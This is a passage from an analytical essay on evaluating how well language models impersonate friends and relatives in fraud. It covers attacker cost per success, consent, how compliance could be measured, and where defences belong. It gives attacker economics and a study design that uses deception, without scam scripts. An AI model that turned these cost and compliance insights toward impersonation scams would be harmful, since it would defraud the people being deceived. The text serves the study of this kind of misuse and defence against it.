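The model is dangerous because each success costs about a fiftieth of what it used to. A developer who looked only at compliance might miss this and call the model safe, since it does slightly worse than a person. Withdrawing the model would do little by itself, because the attacker would switch to the open one and pay 13 cents more per success. If he had to rely on inferred ties and only 60% of them were right, his cost per success with the tested model would rise to about $2.98, assuming that nobody obeys a supposed friend they don't know.

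The pass rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it helps to explain why compliance is high or low, and it is much easier to remeasure when a new model comes out. If tests of several models showed that the pass rate and compliance rise together, developers could use the pass rate as a stand-in for compliance. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Poor imitations may work nearly as well as good ones when the request is short and the name is familiar.

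### Consent and its limits

Imitating one person in a study also uses many other people's data. The person's message history includes replies from everyone who wrote back, and a list of their inferred relationships includes people who have never heard of the study.

Shi and colleagues were careful about consent. They used a conversation only if everyone in it had agreed, and left out the messages of people who hadn't. The owners of the data processed it themselves, so the researchers never saw the raw messages. The people being imitated also controlled what the models sent in their names. An evaluation of how well models infer ties between people could likewise score only the names of people who have agreed and delete the rest.

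Compliance is difficult to measure, because someone who has just agreed to be tricked will be watching for it. Volunteers could instead agree to receive some deceptive messages at unknown times over the next six months, and the friends being impersonated would also consent. Researchers could give each participant $20 at the start and have the false friend ask for $5 of it, so that complying would cost participants money without touching their savings. The researchers would explain the deception immediately afterwards. People would still be somewhat more careful than usual, so the measured compliance rates would probably be too low.

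No responsible study can falsely tell a mother that her daughter is in hospital, so the most damaging version of the scam would remain untested. People with dementia may be among the most likely victims but often can't give valid consent. Volunteers also tend to have friends who like the idea, so they may trust each other more than average. Google faces a milder version of the same problem, and King says the company is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically when it involves deeply held personal beliefs.

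### Whether the model is the right place to intervene

Many people who work on fraud would put the effort into defences other than model evaluations. A bank that delays a first transfer to a new recipient protects the victim whether the caller used a closed model, an open model or a human impersonator. Liu and colleagues make a similar case for email, where verifying the sender works however well a model wrote the message. Google also relies on social defences against large-scale manipulation, and cites them as one reason not to require the most costly security for models that can manipulate people.

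For text, this argument seems mostly right. The small open models are already public, and no evaluation of the next closed model will change that. But evaluations can still be useful. A bank deciding how long to hold a payment, or a phone company deciding how much to spend on caller authentication, would like to know whether impersonating a relative costs an attacker $100 or $2 per success, and how fast that figure is falling. Developers have the newest models months before anyone else, so they can measure it first. The measurements would mainly benefit others, which may be one reason developers haven't made them.

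Most of the voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports assessed had no technical check that the speaker had consented. Adding one would be cheap and would inconvenience few honest customers, though some fraudsters would move to a service without one.

Another worry is that such tests teach attackers. For this reason, Malloy and Tegawende describe only part of their method, but they published the 200 websites and the models' reasoning. Shi and colleagues published their code, arguing that they used methods anyone could find, that criminals already exploit language models, and that defenders need to know how imitations fail. Their finding about which questions exposed the models partly supports the last point.

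A fraudster learns little from reading that 28% of volunteers complied, but would learn a good deal from a ranked list of which stories worked on which relatives. Evaluators could publish compliance rates and costs, and share the messages only with other researchers, banks and regulators. Outsiders then couldn't fully check the work, and a developer that tests its own model has an interest in finding a low compliance rate, so an independent laboratory would be better placed to run the tests.

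Imitating someone can be legitimate. Shi and colleagues mention education, therapy, security testing and preserving how a person wrote. An assistant that drafts emails in its owner's style is also imitating a person who has agreed to it, and probably does so far more often than any fraudster. The text of a prompt rarely shows whether the person being imitated agreed. A developer that trained its model to refuse every imitation would improve its refusal score but annoy its customers, and fraudsters could still use open models. It would do better to check what the imitation asks the recipient to do, since the harm comes from requests for money or login codes.
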